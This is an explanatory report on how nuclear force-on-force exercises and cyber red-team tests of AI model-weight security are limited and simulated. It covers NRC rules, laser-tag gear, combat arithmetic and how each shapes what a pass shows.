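# Rules of engagement and simulation limits in adversarial security exercises, from nuclear mock attacks to tests of AI model weight protection

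## What adversarial security exercises are and why parts of them are simulated

In an adversarial security exercise, a friendly team attacks an organisation's real defences to test whether they work. Nuclear regulators use these exercises to test the guards at power plants. Companies use them to find out whether an intruder could get into their networks and reach what they most want to protect, which at an AI developer is likely to be the model.

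The attackers in these exercises don't do everything real attackers might. They fire blanks and lasers at the guards, and they don't blackmail the engineers. Each limit makes the exercise a little different from the attack it simulates, and anyone who reads the results has to decide how much the difference matters.

### Mock attacks on plants and on networks

A force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack on a guarded site, fought with simulated weapons. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, runs these exercises at nuclear power plants. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, inspectors first use a mock-up of the site to work through possible attacks. A team called the mock adversary force then carries out several commando-style raids, trying to reach the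 plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. The plant's guards try to stop them. A critical account, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, describes the exercises of the years before 2001 as "essentially a sophisticated version of laser tag", a description that fits the equipment fairly well.

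The strength of the mock attackers is based on the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker a site must be able to defeat. The NRC revised that description in 2007 to include attackers who split into several teams and enter at several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. A 2005 law requires an exercise at each plant at least every three years. Before September 2001, the interval was about eight years, and the attackers were a mix of guards from the same plant or other plants and police tactical officers, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The quality of the attack depended on who took part. Today's mock attackers train to an NRC standard and are separate from the guards they fight.

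In a cyber red-team test, authorised testers, called the red team, play the attackers. They send deceptive emails, look for outdated software, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach the flag, a target the organisers agreed on beforehand. A small control team inside the organisation knows about the test, manages the risks and can stop the attack. Most other staff, including the security staff, don't know about it, so the test can show whether the security staff notice an intruder and how they respond, which an ordinary search for software flaws can't. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting AI models from theft lists outside red-teaming among the urgent priorities for leading AI developers, provided the red team reasonably simulates the relevant attackers.

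Both kinds of exercise follow rules of engagement, the agreed limits on what the mock attackers and the defenders may do, where, when and to whom. The Department of Energy's *Rules of Engagement for Exercise Players*, a handbook for mock battles, defines their purpose as controlling the exercise while allowing as much free play as possible. Most of the difficulty in designing a test comes from the conflict between these two aims.

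An artificiality is any way in which an exercise differs from a real attack because of safety, law, cost or convenience. Some artificialities come from the rules of engagement, such as a ban on hand-to-hand fighting. Others are unintended effects of the equipment. For example, a leafy bush may stop a laser beam but would not stop a bullet.

### Model weights and the people who would steal them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by repeatedly adjusting the numbers using huge amounts of data. This happens on a training cluster, a set of linked computers, storage and management systems. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices kept mostly in data centres, though some researchers at AI companies still had copies on their laptops at the time.

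Thieves want a model's weight file because nearly all the expense goes into making it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief doesn't need the chips, data and know-how required to rebuild the model, only its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen weight file works at once, whereas a stolen research idea is useful only to someone able to build on it. Thiergart notes that the thief can also strip out the developer's safety training.

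The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make illicit copying easier to spot or block.

RAND uses two matching scales to describe how well an organisation protects its model weights. Five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, rank attackers by their people, time, money and head start. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank systems by the strongest attacker they are likely to hold off, so an SL3 system is likely to hold off an OC3 attacker.

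| Security level | Attacker it answers to | People and time | Budget for the operation | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with some professional security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less money and skill but real access |
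| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several trades, including spies and burglars, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

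Systems up to SL4 are defined as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, or most of them, but the wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or solidly reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well below these levels. That informal estimate, based on conversations with the companies, is now a year and a half old.

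The operational capacities define whom the mock attackers should represent, as the design basis threat does at a nuclear plant. OC3 groups criminal gangs and disloyal employees together, on the grounds that a robust defence against either takes about the same investment. But a red team that breaks in from outside represents only the gang, and if it fails, the owner learns little about what a disgruntled researcher with a valid login could do.

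### Why testers simulate parts of the attack

Safety, law, cost and the need to keep the site running force testers to simulate parts of an exercise. The NRC's *Training and Qualification of Security Personnel at Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities* (2021), a guide for plant operators, allows artificialities when participants cannot actually carry out an action because it would be impractical or could endanger people or plant equipment.

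Safety is the most obvious of the four reasons when an exercise involves guns. The Department of Energy bans live ammunition and knife fighting, and players may not fire even a simulation weapon when its muzzle is within ten feet of another person. In a computer network the danger is mostly to data and machines, though a careless tester could also disrupt a data centre's power and cooling equipment.

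The law restricts tests of weight protection more than mock gunfights. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at model weights, including bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. A company can authorise testers to attack its own computers, but not to blackmail one of its engineers or break into a supplier's network. Tests therefore leave out whole categories of attack that are among those a foreign intelligence service would be most likely to consider.

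Cost limits the size of the attack. Six testers working for three months put in one and a half person-years of labour. An OC4 operation takes about a hundred person-years, and an OC5 operation takes at least a couple of thousand. No AI developer will hire a red team on that scale, so a test said to represent such an attacker has to simulate most of the operation, usually by giving the red team things that a real attacker would have to work for. Simulation for smaller savings is also common. For example, the Department of Energy lets one laser rocket launcher stand in for several kinds of shoulder-fired weapon because there aren't enough launchers.

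An exercise also has to let the site's ordinary work continue. During an NRC exercise, the plant keeps its normal guards on duty and brings in a second force to do the mock fighting. This takes extra people and has not always been possible. The NRC held no such exercises between September 2001 and February 2003, because they would have distracted guards who were already at the highest level of alert and because its own security staff were fully occupied. AI developers have a similar concern about training clusters, where a test that halts a long training run wastes time on many expensive chips.

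Whether a limit could be removed depends on which of the four reasons lies behind it. More money will buy a longer test or a spare guard force, but testers still couldn't use extortion, because it is illegal.

### What a pass shows

The NRC is careful not to overstate what passing a limited exercise shows about a real attack. Asked whether any exercise can fully prepare a plant for terrorists, it replies that a good security programme, including exercises, should prepare the plant for an attack equivalent to the design basis threat. It does not claim that the plant would be ready for a stronger attacker.

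Even against the intended attacker, though, interpreting the result depends on how each artificiality affects it. An artificiality can make the defences look better than they are, make the attacker look more capable than it really is, add noise that shifts the result in an unknown direction, or leave a defence untested.

Advance notice makes a plant's defenses look stronger than they would be in a surprise attack. The NRC tells plant operators that an exercise is coming, for safety and so that they can arrange the two sets of guards, but real attackers give no warning. Winning the exercise therefore shows only that a plant can defend itself when it is ready.

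The advanced red-teaming that RAND recommends from SL3 upwards is the opposite case, because the testers get to see the system's design and code. An outside gang would have to steal that material or work without it, so the red team has an easier job, and if it still fails, that is stronger evidence that the defences would work against such a gang. But RAND also advises defenders at SL3 to assume an attacker who may have spent longer studying the system than its developers did. A red team with the design and code has no unfair advantage over that attacker, and may still be at a disadvantage.

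The noise that simulation adds to an exercise's results is easiest to see in close-range encounters. Under the Department of Energy's rules, two players who meet within ten feet of each other don't shoot. One shouts a warning, and a controller, the neutral official who enforces safety and judges simulated events, decides which of them is dead, or whether both are. The rulings might average out over a hundred such meetings, but one ruling can decide the outcome of a single raid.

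When an area is off limits, the exercise does not test its defences. The NRC, for example, allows planners to put the control room out of bounds, so the exercise provides no evidence of how well the locks and guards around that room work. Evaluators might mark a result down by some amount for advance notice, but they should record an off-limits area as untested and use some other kind of test to assess it.

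Whether a limit favors the attacker or the defender also affects which result is more informative. If every limit in a test favored the attacker, a pass would be strong evidence and a failure would be open to argument. The reverse would be true if every limit favored the defender. Real tests contain a mixture. The NRC asks planners to keep the number of artificialities down, which is sensible but doesn't go far enough, because one limit that closes off the most likely route to the target can matter more than ten that only add noise.

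Attackers may also try more than once. RAND points out that its estimates of what each class of attacker can do refer to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a cluster's defences would stop any one operation 95 percent of the time, they would very probably pass a single red-team test, but they would have only about a 36 percent chance of stopping all of twenty independent attempts.

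## Running a nuclear mock attack: scripts, safety limits and controller rulings

An NRC exercise takes about four weeks from the day the inspectors arrive. Most of that time is spent deciding what the attackers will do and how to simulate the parts they can't do for real. The NRC keeps its inspectors' procedure secret, but it outlined the order of events in a background paper for its commissioners in February 2026. Much of the detail about safety limits and rulings is in the NRC's 2021 guide, which tells companies how to run the annual exercises they must hold themselves.

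### From planning week to the critique

During the first week on site, called planning week, inspectors walk around the plant, read its written protective strategy and play out attacks on a mock-up. They then write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points they found. Serving members of US Special Operations Command help them, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025.

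Each scenario has a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and staff actions whose complete loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If a set consists of two pumps and a valve, the attackers have to reach all three, and the guards win by keeping them away from any one. The NRC recommends choosing the sets that are hardest to defend, such as those with few components or with components close together.

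Some target sets include actions by the plant's staff, such as opening a valve by hand. The company can count such an action as a defence only if it meets six conditions, including that the staff have enough time, the attackers cannot interfere, and the staff have trained for the task under similar conditions. Without these conditions, a company whose guards lost the mock attack could still argue that its staff would have saved the reactor.

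At the end of planning week, the inspectors give the scenarios to the mock adversary force, which writes a mission narrative, a detailed plan of the attack. The inspectors approve the narrative and pass it to the licensee, the company that runs the plant. The company turns it into a controller matrix, a script of the exercise's events with instructions for simulating any that cannot be performed. If the attackers plan to blow a hole in a fence, the matrix should include instructions for the controller on how to simulate the explosion.

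The company has two weeks, or three from 2027, to write its part of the script while the attackers rehearse. During that time it can also challenge anything in the scenario it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. The guards who will take part in the mock fight aren't supposed to know what is in the script.

During exercise week, a lead controller starts the attack once the supervisor of the real guards and, where necessary, the operating shift manager agree. The attackers start from the first point where the plant's security could notice them. They know only what they could have learned from public tours and from someone playing an insider. The attack ends when the guards have stopped all the attackers, the attackers give up or destroy a complete target set, or the lead controller halts it, for example, because of a real emergency.

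Everyone then meets for a critique. Players who were in a gunfight report how far away the enemy was, how many rounds they fired and over how many seconds, and how likely those shots were to have stopped anyone. A controller who disagrees with a player's account has to explain why. The NRC suggests that evaluators write "not evaluated" rather than "not applicable" beside anything the exercise didn't test, so that readers don't mistake an untested skill for an irrelevant one. The company must enter the weaknesses it finds into its programme for correcting faults.

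### What the players may not do

Planners can declare parts of the plant no-play areas. The NRC mentions the control room and places where work is going on, and it asks for special care around sensitive equipment, radiation zones and confined spaces. Before the exercise, the players learn where these areas are and how the controllers will simulate events there. Attackers who can't reach their target may instead describe exactly where they would put the explosives and how much they would use. This keeps the target in the exercise but leaves out problems they might have met in the last few metres, such as a locked cabinet or a row of identical pumps.

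Players may not operate any plant equipment, and if a player touches it at all, a controller must tell the operations staff immediately.

The NRC wants exercises to cover normal running, refuelling and major maintenance, in daylight and darkness. If a condition is too dangerous or awkward to stage and planners can't find an acceptable way to simulate it, they may work through it on a tabletop mock-up. This can show whether the guards know where to go, but it is poor evidence that they would get there in time.

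Any player can stop the exercise for safety reasons. Everyone then stays where they are and holds fire until a controller restarts the action. The clock stops for both sides during this timeout, but a guard who had four seconds to choose between two staircases may now have four minutes to think, and an attacker who was out of breath can recover. NRC staff acknowledged in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that timeouts and simulations can skew performance.

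The plant's on-duty guards are armed during the mock battle, but they may not help or hinder the players unless a safety problem or a real threat arises. All the players have to ignore them.

The NRC advises planners to keep artificialities few, which they can do by performing more of the attack for real or by dropping the parts that are difficult to simulate. In 2026 the NRC's staff dropped some tactics, including attacks through unattended openings, which are narrow passages across a security boundary. They judged that simulations of these attacks were often unrealistic and didn't give both sides a fair chance to engage. The industry agreed and added that such tactics had produced indeterminate results. Inspectors will use other inspections to look for such weaknesses. The change should make exercises easier to interpret, but passing one will no longer show that a plant's guards can stop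 an attacker who enters through an unattended opening.

### Charging the attackers for a door

When attackers reach a door they are not allowed to blow open, a controller makes them wait for a "task time" that represents the work of breaking through. The NRC wants this time to cover the whole job of setting the charge, moving back to a safe distance, returning after the explosion and going through.

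In an example with invented numbers, setting the charge takes 20 seconds, moving back takes 10, returning takes 10 and going through takes 5, so the correct task time is 45 seconds. The attackers then need 20 seconds to reach a pump room, which holds the last item in their target set. An alarm sounds as they arrive at the door, and the guards need 60 seconds to reach a position covering the pump room.

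| Task time charged | Attackers reach the pump room | Guards reach their position | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (correct) | 65 seconds | 60 seconds | Guards, by 5 seconds |
| 25 seconds (leaves out moving back and returning) | 45 seconds | 60 seconds | Attackers, by 15 seconds |
| 90 seconds (double the correct time) | 110 seconds | 60 seconds | Guards, by 50 seconds |

If the matrix leaves out the retreat and return, the attackers get to the pump first and the plant probably loses an exercise it should have had a good chance of winning. If the matrix allows twice the correct time, the guards still arrive first, but they have almost a minute to settle behind cover, and a very close race looks like an easy win.

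The guards arrive first if their journey takes less time than the attackers' task and run combined. Here the margin is only 5 seconds, so the attackers arrive first if the controller sets the task time more than 5 seconds too short. With a margin of 2 minutes, a 20-second error would hardly have mattered. Errors also add up. If the route had three doors and the time set for each was 10 seconds too short, the attackers would be 30 seconds ahead of where they should be. Passing on a simulated alarm 10 seconds late would also let the attackers arrive first.

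Even the correct time depends on what the attackers carry. The NRC lets them bring portable blast protection, provided it counts as part of their equipment. If a shield halved the time spent moving back and returning, the task time would fall to 35 seconds and the attackers would reach the pump room 5 seconds before the guards. The person writing the matrix has to know about the shield and how much its weight slows the attackers.

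The same arithmetic applies to any test in which attackers must wait as long as a prohibited step would take, such as copying terabytes of model weights out of a training cluster.

### How controllers decide who is dead

Controllers follow the players around the site, and the NRC makes them responsible for deciding who is out of action, though laser gear can help. For explosives, they must determine what a charge would have done to the equipment and people near it. The design basis threat includes criteria for when devices such as fragmentation and smoke grenades put someone out of action.

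A controller has to decide whether a guard's cover would have protected the guard, and whether body armour would have stopped the round. With simulated gas, the controller has to estimate how far it would spread and whether a mask would work against it. Masks also have limitations, especially under stress, so a guard who puts one on in time may still fight less well.

A slow controller can affect the result of an exercise. A player who notices that no controller is watching should stop and contact the lead controller, so an attacker who outruns the controller may have to wait. This is presumably why the NRC wants the controllers who accompany the attackers to be fit enough to keep up and experienced in the role. All controllers need training within the 12 months before an annual exercise.

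Controllers also know the whole scenario, including what the player they are following is expected to do. The NRC asks them to assess any departure from it, so that the exercise still serves its purpose. This is reasonable, since an attacker who enters the wrong building by mistake may waste the week everyone has spent on the exercise. But real attackers improvise, and a controller who knows the script may be too quick to treat a good improvisation as a mistake.

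### Effective, ineffective and indeterminate results

Until 2026, an NRC inspection team gave each exercise one of three main labels. An exercise was effective if the guards protected the target set, and ineffective if the attackers simulated destroying or disabling every component of it. It was indeterminate if something distorted the exercise so badly that the inspectors couldn't determine the outcome.

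Serious errors by controllers could make a result indeterminate. In the example of the door, the attackers' win would mean little because the matrix had left out 20 seconds. A result could also be indeterminate if the guards stopped the attackers with methods that neither the plant's strategy nor their training had anticipated. The inspectors were testing the strategy, and the next shift might not think of the same methods.

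The NRC's figures for 2025 include a fourth label, marginal, for an exercise in which the attackers destroyed part of the target set before the guards stopped them. Of the 33 exercises that year, 30 were effective, one was marginal, two were ineffective and none was indeterminate. Organisers cancelled another three, two of them because of bad weather. From 2018 to 2025, inspectors recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year.

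None of the 33 exercises was rated indeterminate, which is mildly reassuring about the controllers but doesn't show that their rulings were right. Inspectors used that rating only when they noticed a distortion and considered it serious. A task time that was 10 seconds too long could easily have gone unnoticed in one of the 30 exercises rated effective.

An ineffective exercise led to a "green" finding, the lowest of the NRC's four grades of significance. The company had to correct the problem but faced no further regulatory action once it had.

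### The April 2026 decision

The NRC once ran three exercises at each plant per three-year cycle but had cut that to two by 2014. The NRC (2025) then rewrote its inspection procedure to require only one, starting in January 2026. A month after the change took effect, NRC staff asked to go back to two. They argued that a single exercise could end quickly, test only a narrow line of attack or give too much weight to artificialities.

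A second exercise makes a weakness more likely to show up, which supports the staff's position. If a plant's strategy would fail against one raid in five, one exercise has a 20 percent chance of revealing the problem, and two independent exercises have a 36 percent chance. The second exercise also gives the inspectors evidence to use if a controller ruins the first.

In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memo issued in April, the commissioners rejected the staff's recommendation to run two NRC exercises per inspection and stop observing the company's own. They kept one NRC exercise per inspection, along with a separate inspection of an exercise that the company runs. They approved the staff's proposals to give companies a larger role in writing scenarios and to describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. In a much bigger change, they ordered the NRC to stop running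 exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and to observe a single exercise run by the company instead.

For now, a company can write its own scenario, mission narrative and controller matrix, subject to NRC approval. The NRC still picks the target sets, the lines of attack and the features of the design basis threat to include. The mock attackers previously wrote the mission narrative, so under this option the company plans the attack it is supposed to defeat.

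Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Groom argued that companies know their plants better than the NRC does and will make the scenarios more realistic. Groom also thinks removing the labels will get both sides to think about what they can learn instead of who won. The NRC's staff had made a similar argument, adding that the labels encouraged disputes over scenario planning. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wanted to go further and in July 2025 asked the NRC to abolish NRC-led exercises at operating plants.

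Saving resources was also part of the case. The wider overhaul of security inspections will use about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The staff estimated that, for a pair of exercises, inspectors would need 32 working hours to approve a company's scenarios, compared with 96 to develop their own.

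In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has followed these exercises for decades, responded by calling the planned replacement a "stage-managed event" and comparing it to professional wrestling. Lyman argues that letting plant managers run their own tests creates an unacceptable conflict of interest and violates the NRC's mandate from Congress.

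Lyman's objection has a history. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. The industry then proposed running the exercises itself while the NRC watched. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests, called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC was about to accept the proposal when the attacks of September 2001 made that politically impossible. Congress later required the exercises by law.

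Groom is probably right that companies know their plants best. They know how thick the doors are and how long it takes to run up the stairs, and a matrix written without that knowledge will contain mistakes. But a company also benefits from every extra second the matrix adds to the attackers' tasks, and inspectors with 32 hours to check the scenarios may not notice a task time that is too long. An AI developer that writes the script for a test of its own cluster has the same incentive.

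The NRC's account of how it limits conflicts of interest further supports Lyman's argument. The agency relies on an independent mock adversary force, standard laser gear and scenarios it develops itself, but it uses none of these when it observes a company's exercise. Even the existing system is not fully independent, because the Nuclear Energy Institute manages one of the two mock adversary forces and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers oversee both.

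It is less clear whether the 2028 arrangement would be legal. The 2005 law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include these exercises, and to mitigate conflicts of interest as it judges necessary. The NRC could argue that watching and judging a company's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. It would have more trouble showing that it had mitigated the conflict of interest if the company had written the attack and supplied the attackers.

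Without the "effective" and "ineffective" labels, the NRC can no longer give Congress an annual count of failed exercises, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether plants are doing better or worse than before. The staff are right that artificialities can make a bare label misleading, but inspectors could have kept the label and listed the artificialities beside it. The commissioners have told the staff to respond promptly to any significant decline in performance, which the staff will now have to detect by other means. The plan for the move to company-run exercises is due by June 2028.

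## Simulated gunfire: what laser gear measures and what it misses

In most NRC exercises before September 2001, guards and attackers pointed rubber guns at each other, and controllers decided who had shot whom. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed reports on 80 of these inspections. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) describes an exercise in which the controllers couldn't tell when anyone fired or whether the shots hit. The exercise could still have shown whether the guards reached their positions in time, but it was almost useless as a test of the gunfight. The NRC replied that the issues in GAO's report were relatively minor, which is hard to accept when controllers couldn't score the shooting.

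A few exercises of that period used laser guns instead. According to the report on one of them, the lasers simulated the stress of a real fight and helped inspectors judge both the plan and the guards carrying it out. The Department of Energy already used lasers at most of its exercises. NRC-led exercises now use them too, but lasers haven't completely replaced rubber guns. GAO accepted that rubber guns could be the most practical choice in very confined spaces, and the NRC's 2021 guide still recommends that controllers train with dummy guns as well as lasers.

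### From the trigger to the alarm

The laser gear is called the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES). The US Army has used versions of it since the early 1980s. Each weapon carries a laser transmitter, and each player wears light sensors on a harness and around the helmet. The most detailed description is *Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) Individual Weapon System (IWS)* (2010), a specification from PEO STRI, the office that buys the Army's training equipment.

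When a player fires a blank, the shot triggers the transmitter to send a coded pulse of infrared light that identifies the shooter, the weapon and the ammunition. If the pulse reaches another player's sensors, a small computer on the harness decodes it and looks up the probability that such a round would kill someone, with or without body armour. The computer then records a kill, a hit or a near miss.

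A kill sets off an alarm that sounds for at least 30 seconds unless the player acknowledges it. Within half a second, the harness also disables the player's own transmitter so that the player can't keep shooting. A near miss produces only a short beep. The harness stores the last 500 events, including the time of each shot that reached it, who fired and whether the shooter was on the same side. Tampering with the harness registers as a kill, and controllers can also declare a player dead with a key fob.

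The Army required the laser gear to register at least 95 percent of rifle shots at around 25°C, and at least 90 percent in colder or hotter weather, when a certified marksman aimed at the centre of the target in clear air. For machine guns, the minimum at around 25°C was 85 percent for a burst of six to nine shots at three targets standing side by side. Manufacturers had to meet these figures in tests, and the figures don't measure how often hits register when tired people shoot at each other in the rain.

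The gear can also score a hit when a bullet would have missed. At half a weapon's effective range, the specification allows shots to count as hits within an area up to 1.5 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. A person is about half a metre wide, so a shot that passed half a metre from the target's shoulder could still count. The size of this area depends partly on how the beam spreads. Andrews, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical modeling of the MILES hit profiles*, treated the laser as a slow optical communication link and compared their model with tests at up to 100 metres in a tunnel at Kennedy Space Center and at longer ranges outdoors.

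### How a laser beam differs from a bullet

The best-known difference between laser fire and real gunfire is that flimsy objects can stop a laser. Magnuson (2023), in *Army to Replace ‘Laser Tag’ System for Soldier Training*, quotes Ray Chandler of Lockheed Martin complaining that a leaf or a raindrop can send the beam astray and that a cardboard box will block it. Lockheed was preparing to compete for the contract to replace MILES, so Chandler had a reason to emphasize its faults, but the Department of Energy's handbook makes the same point about leafy bushes. Window glass can also reflect or weaken the beam, depending on its coating and the angle.

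This error favours whichever side relies more on flimsy cover. Attackers who shelter behind a hedge or a sheet of plywood while crossing the site benefit a good deal, while guards in prepared positions, behind walls that would stop a real bullet, don't benefit at all. In an office corridor, the error may favour the guards instead if they are the ones crouching behind partitions.

Laser light also arrives at once and in a straight line, and Chandler noted that MILES cannot take a weapon's ballistics into account. A rifle bullet travelling at 900 metres per second takes about a ninth of a second to cover 100 metres, during which a person running at 5 metres per second moves about 55 centimetres. A shooter firing real bullets therefore has to aim ahead of a runner, which laser gear doesn't require. This usually favours the guards, since the attackers do most of the running. Bullet drop matters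 less at a power plant, because it is only about 6 centimetres over 100 metres.

The sensors sit only on the harness and helmet, so a shot at an exposed leg may not register, which helps anyone fighting from partial cover. The Army required the sensors to detect shots from every direction around the player, but only up to 45 degrees above or below horizontal. A guard on a roof 10 metres up therefore can't count on registering a hit on an attacker less than 10 metres from the foot of the wall. This gap favours the attackers at sites where guards hold the high positions.

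Under the Army's specification, the M240 machine gun transmits the same weapon code as the M16 rifle, although it fires a more powerful round, so the side with the machine gun may get too little credit for hits on players in body armour. MILES also can't simulate indirect fire, meaning fire that drops onto a target from out of sight. Because a laser beam can't reach round a corner as a grenade blast can, controllers have to rule on grenades themselves. If the attackers throw most of the grenades, slow rulings favour the guards, who can keep shooting after the blast should have stopped them.

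No equipment can make the players afraid of dying. In a real fight, guards can pin attackers down with shots that hit nobody, because people tend to keep their heads down when they hear bullets passing. In an exercise, a near miss only makes a beep, and a determined player may keep running. This favours the attackers, though less so if the real attackers would have been willing to die. The lack of real danger can also favour the defence. GAO reported in 2003 that plant guards were unsure when the law let them use deadly force and might hesitate in a real attack, but a guard firing blanks at a colleague has much less reason to hesitate.

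I don't expect these errors to cancel out. Some favour the attackers and others the guards, but their sizes depend on the site, the weather and the plan of attack.

### What a one-sided error does to the result

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat that shows how much missed hits can matter. Suppose that each guard puts attackers out of action at a rate *g*, and each attacker puts guards out of action at a rate *a*. With *G* guards and *A* attackers still fighting, the losses are:

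- attackers lost per minute = *g* × *G*
- guards lost per minute = *a* × *A*

It follows that *gG*² − *aA*² stays the same throughout the fight. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. The numbers are squared because an extra fighter both adds a gun and gives the enemy another target.

If ten guards fight eight attackers who shoot equally well, both rates are 1. The guards' strength is 10² = 100 and the attackers' is 8² = 64, so the guards win with six still standing (the square root of 36). If the gear registers only 60 percent of the guards' true hits but all of the attackers', the guards' strength falls to 0.6 × 100 = 60. They then lose by 60 to 64, leaving two attackers able to reach the target. With all of the attackers' hits still registering, the guards lose whenever the gear registers less than 64 percent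 of theirs.

Gear that met the Army's minimum wouldn't cause this. If 90 percent of the guards' hits and 95 percent of the attackers' registered, the guards would still win 90 to about 61. It would take something worse, such as badly aligned lasers or a hedge along the attackers' route.

An error that affects both sides equally may still change the result of an exercise. If only 60 percent of each side's hits registered, the guards would still win with six left, but the fight would last about two-thirds longer. Attackers who need only a few minutes to sabotage a pump could use the extra time to do it.

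The model assumes that everyone can see and shoot at every opponent, that fighters switch targets as soon as someone falls, and that their accuracy never changes. It also assumes that nobody hides, retreats or arrives late. Few of these assumptions hold inside a power plant. If the fight consists of one-on-one duels in a corridor, each side's strength depends on its number of fighters instead of the square of that number, and the guards' lead is only 10 to 8. They would then lose if the gear registered fewer than 80 percent of their hits, so unregistered hits can matter even more indoors.

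The model also leaves out luck, which matters a lot with so few people. Suppose chance decides who is eliminated next, with odds that depend on how many people each side has left and how well its hits register. The ten guards then win about 79 percent of fights when the gear works perfectly and about 44 percent when it fails to register two-fifths of their hits. The result of one exercise could not reveal even this large a difference, because the guards could easily win with bad gear or lose with good gear.

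The fault is easier to find by checking the equipment. Before the exercise, controllers can fire every weapon at a test harness from several distances and compare the two sides' results. They can also issue both sides' gear from one mixed pool, so that one team doesn't get all the worst sets. Afterwards they can compare each side's hits with its shots, although a difference might only mean that one side shot better. A test of weight protection needs a similar check on the monitoring tools that measure how much data the red team copied out. If those tools miss part of the traffic, the defence will look better than it is.

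### Who supplies the gear

For the exercises it leads, the NRC borrows laser gear and blank-firing weapons from the Department of Energy, which has its own standard for testing, maintaining and calibrating them. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to consider letting plant owners use their own gear. The commissioners told their staff to look into the idea, and the staff concluded that the owners' gear varied so much in safety and capability that its use in NRC-led exercises was severely limited.

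By then, plant owners wanted to put off the approval process. Gross (2019), in *Use of Licensee Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) Equipment*, told the NRC on the Institute's behalf that they now saw it as "an unnecessary distraction." The NRC later described this as a preference for government-supplied gear, but in the letter Gross asked only for a delay.

The safety modifications matter because these weapons look and handle much like real ones, at a site where other guards carry live ammunition. NRC's *Licensee-Owned Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement Systems Used During Force-on-Force Inspections* (2020), which contains voluntary standards, calls for a firing pin 3 millimetres off centre, so that it can't strike the primer of a live cartridge, and a magazine that won't accept live rounds. If a live round goes off anyway, six holes drilled in the barrel release the pressure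 and stop the bullet within about six inches.

The standards are much less exact about capability. They require regular calibration and gear that is "operable, reliable, and able to perform its intended function", but they set no minimum rate at which hits must register. They do require records of who was put out of action and when, whether the laser or a controller did it, how many rounds each shooter fired, and how many near misses there were. An inspector could use those records to look for one-sided errors like the one in the Lanchester example. I think adding a minimum hit rate, tested separately for each side's weapons, would be more useful than adding any further detail about the barrel.

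The move to company-run exercises after 2028 makes the question more pressing. The NRC's commissioners have told its staff to work with the industry and others to find and reduce any unintended effects of giving up the government's gear. Results from different plants will probably be harder to compare, and the company being tested may supply and maintain the attackers' lasers as well as its own. Twelve attackers should beat ten equally skilled guards by 144 to 100, but if only 60 percent of the attackers' hits registered, the guards would win by 100 to 86. This could happen without any cheating if the company aligned the attackers' lasers less carefully than its own.

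The gear may also change before then. Magnuson reports that the Army hopes to field a successor to MILES in about 2027 and doesn't want another laser system. Lockheed's candidate uses satellite positioning and a sensor on the barrel to calculate where a shot would go, and it can account for ballistics. This should help with leaves and cardboard, but satellite signals are weak inside thick concrete buildings, where an attack on a reactor would probably end. Plant owners may therefore keep their lasers, or use different systems indoors and outdoors, and a common standard would then have to cover both kinds of gear.

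## Writing the rules for a cyber red team: scope, forbidden actions and the power to stop

Most of what a cyber red team does is a real attack, so it doesn't need simulation equipment such as laser gear. Its deceptive emails reach real staff, and the passwords it steals give it access to real machines. One careless command could crash a payment system, so the organisers write down the limits before the attack begins.

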